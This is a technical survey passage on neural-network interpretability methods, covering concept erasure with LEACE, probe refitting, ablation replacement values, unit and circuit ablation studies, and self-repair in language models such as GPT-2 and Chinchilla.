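*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score at the class average, so every class gets the same average score. For the usual loss functions, which are convex, variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well.

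LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Its formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation over the whole dataset. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. P then picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from the original activations. For a yes-or-no property, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that simply deleting a concept's direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations already average zero, vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated.

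LEACE doesn't use a probe to choose the direction, so it avoids the arbitrary choice between h1 and h2. If A is 1 half the time and independent of B, LEACE sets both h1 and h2 to ½ on every input and leaves h3 unchanged. The sum s and the output are then always 1, so the output is wrong whenever A is 0. If B always equals A, however, neither LEACE nor any other linear eraser can remove A without also removing B.

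*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. With iterative projection, deleting random directions did more damage than erasing the property itself, both for grammatical relations and for the 45 parts of speech. With LEACE, erasing the 45 parts of speech lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%, and erasing grammatical relations lowered it to 86.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at about 94% in both cases. BERT therefore seemed to use both properties, but the drops were about 23 and 7 percentage points, compared with 82 and 87 in the original study.

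Because LEACE changes so little else in the activations, researchers can apply it at every layer. They must fit the erasers in order, each to activations already altered by the earlier erasers. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information throughout a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters raised its prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while random deletion had no effect. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.16, so even a well-controlled experiment can greatly overestimate how much a model relies on a property.

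The guarantee applies on average over a whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier might be unable to tell men from women across all professions and still succeed among nurses.

### The refit check

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested how often deleting a single direction leaves the information in place. The experiments used three tasks that require a network to keep track of something as it reads a sequence:

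- **Parity:** whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- **Permutations:** which of six arrangements results from a series of rearrangements of three objects.
- **Brackets:** how many brackets are still open, up to ten.

Jiang trained five kinds of network on each task: transformers, two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which also carry a running state from one token to the next. Each network had four layers and 128 numbers per token in its main stream. Jiang trained each combination of network type and task four times, producing 60 networks.

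Training a new probe after the deletion tests whether the information is gone. If it is, the new probe should fail. In the first layer of the bracket transformers, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. In the last layer of Mamba on parity, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

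Deleting one direction reduced the bracket networks' task accuracy by close to a third, even though the new probes were as accurate as before. Jiang reports losses between 0% and 4.9% on parity and permutations. In a control experiment in the appendix, losses on parity were larger, averaging 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the small losses may depend on details of the measurement. As long as the layer still contains the information, the size of the loss doesn't show whether the network needs it.

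Some erasures have almost no effect simply because the activations barely vary along the deleted direction, so deleting it hardly changes them, whether or not the network uses them. In a larger, pretrained Mamba model that Jiang also studied, the activations varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one.

### Erasing a whole subspace

Jiang then applied iterative nullspace projection, deleting up to 100 directions, and compared the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that a network lost:

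relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after erasure) / (original accuracy − chance)

On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture had relative drops between 78% and 98%, while the random subspaces cost at most 3.9%. Networks that had seemed not to need the information now failed without these directions. Four of the combinations show how much the strength of this evidence varies:

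| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Drop from erasure | Drop from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.500) | 46.4% | 0.0% |

The Mamba-2 results are convincing, since the new probes were almost at chance and the networks failed. The LSTM result fails Jiang's own check because a new probe could still read parity 85.9% of the time. The drop in performance therefore shows that the network depended on the deleted directions, but not that it needed the information itself. Every run reached chance within the 100-direction limit in only three of the 15 combinations.

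On the bracket task, 100 directions were too many for a fair test, because deleting a random subspace that large reduced performance by between 31% and 64%. The contrast was clearer with 32 directions, where erasure reduced the transformer's performance by 83% and deleting a random subspace reduced it by 4%. The LSTM's reductions were 57% and 28%, which is much weaker evidence that it uses the erased information.

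Mamba's average on parity doesn't show that erasure had no effect on performance in one run. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, barely above chance, yet the network solved the task. Parity may have survived in a non-linear form, but the result is still puzzling because it came from the last layer, after which such networks usually have only a rescaling step and the output weights. One run out of 60 isn't enough to determine what happened.

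Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, and deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. On parity, the average drops were 71% for Pythia and 89% for Mamba, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random subspaces were deleted. But only four of the 16 runs across both models and the parity and bracket tasks reached chance before the 256-dimension limit, so the erasure was usually incomplete. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for Pythia on parity.

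### The layer that reads best

Jiang went through the pretrained models layer by layer on the bracket task, deleting each layer's probe direction. The most readable layer was never the one where deletion did most damage:

| Model | Layer with best probe | Drop there | Layer with largest drop | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
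| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

These figures come from deleting single directions, so they measure how fragile each layer's representation is, not where the network needs the information. The pattern also doesn't hold for every task. On parity, Pythia-160M's best probe and largest drop were both at layer 11, though the drop was only 3.6%.

In BERT, by contrast, part of speech is easiest to read in the earlier layers, but *LEACE* found that erasing it did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention will have the most effect, which can be an earlier or a later layer.

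### Writing a board position into Othello-GPT

Instead of erasing information, researchers can write in something false and see whether the output changes to match. Like activation patching, this tests sufficiency.

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move just 0.01% of the time.

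Probes with a hidden layer could read the contents of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while linear probes never did better than about 20%. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported a different disc there:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error relative to the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. The probe's weights stay fixed. The researchers edited five successive layers because, after a single edit, the next layer could restore the original disc using information the edit hadn't changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers read and write. Controlling the board representation can require edits to several layers, even when one layer is enough to read it.

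Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on each edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network was not just recalling move lists that matched the edited boards.

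The linear probes performed poorly because they were trained on the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probe accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. A linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, because that requires the same kind of comparison as deciding whether A and B differ.

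With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding one vector at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc worked even better, with 0.02 errors.

These edits show that changing the represented board is enough to change the predicted moves, but not that the network always needs the board to predict them. In the two-path example with A = 0, setting h1 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, even though deleting h1 when A = 1 has no effect. Othello-GPT seems to have another way to find legal moves, too. Nanda and colleagues found cases, starting around the middle of the game, where the right moves were readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. The board representation could still influence the moves in late positions, where editing it worked with an average of 0.112 errors.

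Accurate edits also don't mean that the network keeps a complete and reliable representation of the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes later evidence that the representation is fragile, especially for different boards with the same legal moves. Li and colleagues' test could easily miss this weakness because it scored only the moves.

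A successful edit also doesn't identify a unique direction. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games, including a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The probe directions for this variant and ordinary Othello were only moderately similar (an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means identical), yet probes trained on one game could edit the model's representation of the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes. They added these vectors at all eight layers at once, which they caution may be a stronger intervention than necessary, and they leave open how far later layers would compensate for an edit at a single layer.

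## Removing units and measuring the loss in performance

Erasing a property takes one kind of information out of a layer. Ablation takes out a component, such as a unit or an attention head, along with whatever information it carries, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a property first. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record its average loss or logit difference.
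2. Replace the component's activation with an uninformative value and run the network again on the same inputs, without retraining it.
3. Subtract one result from the other.

A loss rises as performance gets worse, so

ablation effect = loss with the component ablated − loss of the intact network

With a logit difference, the drop in performance is the original value minus the value after ablation. Many studies report accuracy instead, which is less sensitive. If an ablation lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the right answer still scores higher than its rival, so accuracy stays the same.

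### What to put in the component's place

An ablated component needs a replacement value, just as a missing input feature does. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the activation from another, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation, a newer method, uses the constant that reduces performance least.

In the two-path example, suppose that A is 1 half the time. Zeroing h1 changes nothing, because h2 alone is enough to bring the output to 1. Setting h1 to its mean of 0.5 does no harm when A is 1, but when A is 0 it moves the output from 0 to 0.5. A resampled h1 is 1 half the time, which makes the output 1 even if A is 0. Zeroing h1 and h2 together fixes the output at 0. The table gives the average squared difference between the ablated and original outputs:

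| Replacement | h1 ablated | h1 and h2 ablated | h3 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Resampled | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Every method correctly gives h3 an effect of zero, but the methods disagree about h1. Replacing h1 with its mean or a resampled value hurts performance only because of the value inserted, since the network loses no performance when h1 is set to zero. Zeroing one unit at a time would suggest that neither h1 nor h2 matters, although the output depends only on those two units.

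Zero ablation can disrupt a network more than mean ablation does. Suppose that a unit k outputs 1 on every input and that a later unit computes ReLU(A + k − 1), where A is between 0 and 1. The later unit normally outputs A. Zeroing k makes it output 0 on every input, so k looks essential. Mean ablation leaves k at 1, its average, and has no effect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. For k, zero ablation shows that the network needs k's usual value, and mean ablation shows that k carries no information about the input.

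### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can do harm. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts information that is false or that conflicts with what the other components carry. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two equally common inputs apart. If that component's information is missing, the classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5. If the component instead carries its activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, which is far worse.

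To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson choose the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(f(x; a), f(x)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's original output, f(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the loss and E is the average over the dataset. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Any such method either uses a constant or draws one at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

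There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant in small steps. If the error is squared error and the output depends on the component in a simple linear way, the mean is already the best constant. The cap in the two-path example breaks the linearity condition, which is why replacing h1 with its mean does worse than replacing it with zero.

One study compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". It ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation. These results suggest that most of the damage in a typical ablation came from the replacement value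 rather than the loss of information.

The method also lowers the measured loss of small circuits. Li and Janson searched for circuits of about 1,000 connections, out of more than 32,000 in the model, and ablated the rest. The loss was 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampled values.

These are the most favourable figures that a constant can produce, as Li and Janson intended. They define a component's importance by the best the model could do without it, rather than by what would happen if someone switched it off. A component with the same output on every input, like k, has no importance by their definition. The constants are also fitted to the task, so they can preserve anything that all of its prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

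### How often the choice matters

In some experiments, the choice of replacement value makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads most important for school mathematics problems from Llama 3.1 8B. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3% when mean values did. Removing five random heads lowered it by only about 6%, so the conclusion that the selected heads matter holds with either replacement.

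One reason for such agreement is that many activations average close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with each of several grammatical patterns. In five model families, including Llama and Mistral, the drops in performance under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where mean activations are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Mean ablation of these units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units, so a drop is hard to interpret without a random control.

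The choice of replacement values matters much more when a researcher keeps a circuit and replaces everything else than when they remove the circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the results of removing a circuit differed by at most seven percentage points between zero, mean and resample ablation. When the researchers kept only the circuit, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Keeping only a few components makes nearly all of the input to each later step artificial, whereas removing a few changes only a small part of it.

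### Memorised labels and selective units

Much of what researchers know about single-unit ablation comes from image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for small photographs, and a 50-layer network for the large ImageNet collection. The last two were convolutional networks, in which each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so ablating a unit means removing its responses at all positions. They replaced the responses with zeros, after finding in the 11-layer network that replacing them with their mean reduced performance more.

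Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether networks that memorise their training data depend more on individual units. To force some networks to memorise, they shuffled the labels of a fraction of the training images, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They then removed units in ten different random orders and tracked accuracy on the training images, because accuracy on new images would be uninformative for a network trained on random labels. The networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy considerably faster. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be necessary.

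The same pattern appeared in networks trained without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that performed best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that performed worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

A network can also be robust to ablation because it stores the same information in several units, as the two-path example stores A in both h1 and h2. Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage this copying by switching off a random fraction of units at each step. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout and found that they were robust to ablation up to about the fraction of units that dropout had removed. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels again did much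 worse than the others.

The best-known result from Morcos and colleagues is that removing units that respond strongly to one class did little or no more harm than removing other units. It should have done the most harm if the networks relied mainly on those selective units. In the digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In the 11-layer network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm, mainly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even make a network worse.

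### The bed unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that the average over all classes hides what selective units do. They studied two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet or 365 kinds of scene.

Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy over the 365 scene classes only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50%. Because every class counts equally in the average, even a loss of 50 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

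Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. However, removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy for the most affected class. For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%.

Picking the class with the largest drop out of 365 exaggerates the effect somewhat, because each class had only 200 test images and a few classes will do badly by chance. The researchers also ran the analysis on random directions, each a mixture of many units, where the same bias applies. The largest drops were smaller for random directions than for single units, so the specialisation seems real.

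The two studies' measurements are consistent. A unit's importance depends on the dataset and metric. For example, a unit that hardly matters across 365 kinds of scene may matter a great deal for recognising bedrooms.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Removing units one at a time can also understate what a group of units does. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested groups of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed the network's ability to tell that scene from all others. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to test the groups, so that chance effects in the ranking would not inflate the results.

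The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. On a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%, the results were:

| Units zeroed in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

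The 20 units were therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for this test, given the rest of the network. The pattern held across the 365 scenes, where removing the top 20 units for a scene lowered accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. The 3.6% figure comes from keeping a few units and zeroing the rest. The choice of replacement value can matter most in this kind of test, so the drop might be larger with means or resampled values.

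Bau and colleagues obtained names such as "snow" and "trees" separately from the ablations, by comparing where each unit was active with the objects that another program had marked in the image. The drop in accuracy shows only that recognising ski resorts depends on these units. Removing a unit that responded to any bright, uneven texture might produce the same drop.

An image generator allows a more direct check, because the picture shows the effect of an ablation. Bau and colleagues removed 20 units associated with trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half the tree pixels disappeared, other objects stayed intact, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had covered. These changes are much more informative than a fall in accuracy, though they don't explain how the units help produce a tree.

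### Sharing credit between units

A network with thousands of units has too many groups of units to test them all. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values by treating units as the players and the network's performance as the payoff. A unit's score is the average change in performance when it is restored, with units restored in random order and absent units held at their means. In the two-path example, h1 and h2 share the credit equally and h3 gets none, whereas zeroing one unit at a time gives all three a score of zero.

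Exact scores are infeasible to compute here too, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders. They skip the part of each order where so many units are missing that the network no longer works, and concentrate the sampling on units near the cut-off for the top 100. Each of these shortcuts made the calculation roughly ten times faster.

In Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 convolutional units, removing the ten units that the method scored highest lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random units had no effect, so someone who had tested only random units could easily have concluded that no small set of units matters.

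Some scores were negative, meaning that the network did better without the unit. Ghorbani and Zou used these scores to repair a network that classified faces by gender and was much less accurate for Black women. Without knowing what the units computed, they removed the ones with the most negative scores, which raised accuracy for that group from 54.7% to 81.9% with only a small loss on the original test data.

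As with input features, Shapley scores can't distinguish two units that each suffice alone from two that are useless without each other. Testing the units individually and then together would distinguish the two cases.

### Units that decode well

Probes offer another way to choose which units to remove. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether the units from which a probe can best read a class are the ones the network uses to recognise it, in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they divided the units in a layer into 16 groups of equal size by selectivity and average activity. They trained a linear probe on each group, then zeroed the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

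The groups of units that gave the best probes only partly overlapped with those whose removal hurt performance most. Probes did best on groups that responded either much more or much less to a class than to other classes. Ablation hurt performance most when it removed units that were both selective for the class and highly active. In AlexNet, removing one such group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average in the network's ranking of classes, while removing the units that responded much less to the class had no effect.

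The experiment's design accounts for some of this mismatch. The test used only pictures of the class in question, and setting a unit to zero changes a highly active unit more than a nearly inactive one. A unit that is nearly inactive on pictures of bookcases therefore hardly changes when it is zeroed, but it might still help the network decide that a picture of a wardrobe does not show a bookcase. The study shows that decodability doesn't predict the effect of this particular ablation, but it doesn't show that the network never uses the other units.

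### Four neurons in a language model

Recent work has found the same kind of redundancy in language models as in the two-path example. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to an input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures prediction error. A model that always chose evenly among 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20.

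The number of neurons needed ranged from three to 45. In the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, zeroing three raised perplexity from about 10 to over 22,000. Most of these neurons were in the MLPs' down-projections, which produce the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream. For two small Llama 3.2 models, the researchers tested every combination of the four neurons they had found:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, 1 billion parameters | Perplexity, 3 billion parameters |
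|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

A study that removes one neuron at a time can find almost no effect, even when the neurons matter as a group. Later components can also change their output to offset an ablation (self-repair). A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is unused.

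After the ablation, three models with about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks. Qin and colleagues conclude, partly from this result, that the neurons control core language processing. That doesn't follow, because cutting a computer's power supply also stops every program, even though the power supply doesn't run any of them. The size of the collapse also suggests that setting the neurons to zero did more than remove information. A model that guessed evenly among all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, and the ablated models did worse than that. Mean ablation would help to show whether the models need the information these neurons carry or, as with k, only their usual values.

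### Circuits that damage every task

If removing a component causes a large drop in performance on one task, that is weak evidence that the component is specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked this for circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used an attribution method based on Integrated Gradients to find the top 10% of components. The task's circuit was the set of components that made the top 10% for at least half the examples.

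They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Since removing any large set of components is likely to do some harm, they compared the result with a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched in size and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

By this measure, the circuits mattered for every task except Boolean logic, where the effect was small. Li and Subramani then went beyond the usual test by removing each task's circuit and measuring performance on the other five tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With RelP as the attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points.

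The circuits shared many components. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs, each containing thousands of neurons. Removing these probably damages so much general processing that we can learn little about addition or logic in particular from the drop in performance.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. But those neurons made up only 3.9% of the circuit for a typical example, so most of the neurons that seemed important for one sum or question did not recur across the task's other examples. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions, so they don't depend on setting activations to zero.

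Some larger components seem to be specialised. Li and Subramani removed the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's, which eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% of accuracy on the other tasks. The five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B are a clearer case, since removing them lowered performance on general tests by only 1%. That supports the claim that the model depends on those heads mainly for mathematics, but it doesn't show whether they carry out the arithmetic, copy numbers from the question, or do something else that mathematics problems need.

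## How other parts of the network compensate for a removed part

Self-repair, in which later components offset an ablation, can make an important component look unimportant. Much of what researchers know about it comes from one small language model and a task about names.

### The name circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out much of how the model chooses the name. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

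A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does something similar:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared.
2. At the last word, other heads use this signal to turn attention away from "John".
3. Name-moving heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises the logit for "Mary".

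The researchers worked backwards from the output, swapping in activations from sentences with three unrelated names to see which heads affected the logit difference. The main name movers were heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the number before the point is the layer. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

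When Wang and colleagues ablated the main name movers, several late heads that normally contribute little began to copy the name instead. They called these heads backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the other heads compensate. On the paper's sentences, the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57, of which the three main name-mover heads directly contributed 2.52. Yet zeroing all three lowered the difference by only 0.28, to 2.29.

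Eight backup heads, the usual explanation for the compensation, account for only about half of it. Their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the removal, a gain of 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Some of this second gain probably comes from head 10.7, which suppresses names that earlier heads promote and so has less to suppress once those heads are removed.

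### The Hydra effect

A component's direct effect is how much its own addition to the residual stream contributes to a token's logit. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let the rest of the network recompute. One would expect ablation to lower the logit by at least the direct effect, and by more if later components needed the missing output.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a layer from a language model usually lowers the logit of the model's top answer by less than the layer directly contributes to it. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

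In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

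In Chinchilla, the direct effect of the attention layer at layer 23 of 32 explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated for its ablation. Almost all of that compensation came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, not from other attention layers taking over. Chinchilla compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested might teach networks to compensate.

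### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the comparison between the two effects into a measure:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow set of prompts. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The network compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but this self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, so that the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear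 mechanism.

Part of the repair doesn't require any other head or neuron to respond. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a lower value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

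Suppose the original logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the loss. Across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough.

Some MLP neurons also cancel part of what an earlier head added. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the compensation in the last MLP, but they differed from prompt to prompt. In one test, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

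The two-path example contains a unit of this kind. Its output is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), and the unit that computes the subtracted term can be called the cap unit. When A is 1:

| h1 | h2 | ReLU(s) | Cap unit's contribution | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing h1 lowers ReLU(s) by 1, but the cap unit stops subtracting 1, so the output doesn't change. Self-repair is 0 − (−1) = 1, which fully offsets the drop, and it doesn't require any unit that detects the removal.

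Rushing and Nanda speculate that self-repair may be a by-product of how transformers build up a prediction. Each layer may reduce errors in the draft prediction carried by the residual stream, so a later head can make up for what an earlier one failed to do. In support, they found that the backup name movers also move names in more general text. These heads began to do so in the name task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. They may therefore act as backups in this one task without having a special backup function. However, some basic heads, including those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

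### Interactions between ablations

For two units, the interaction is the part of their joint effect that the separate ablations don't predict:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second

In the two-path example with A = 1, removing h1 or h2 alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If a unit needs both P and Q, removing either or both lowers its output by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The sign of the interaction distinguishes these two cases, which Shapley values can't do.

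Gong and colleagues made the same comparison for groups of heads in the name circuit:

| Heads zeroed | Sum of the separate drops in logit difference | Drop when zeroed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads alone seems to have little effect. Even with all 11 heads removed, the logit difference remains at about half its original value of 2.57, so the model has other ways to favour the right name.

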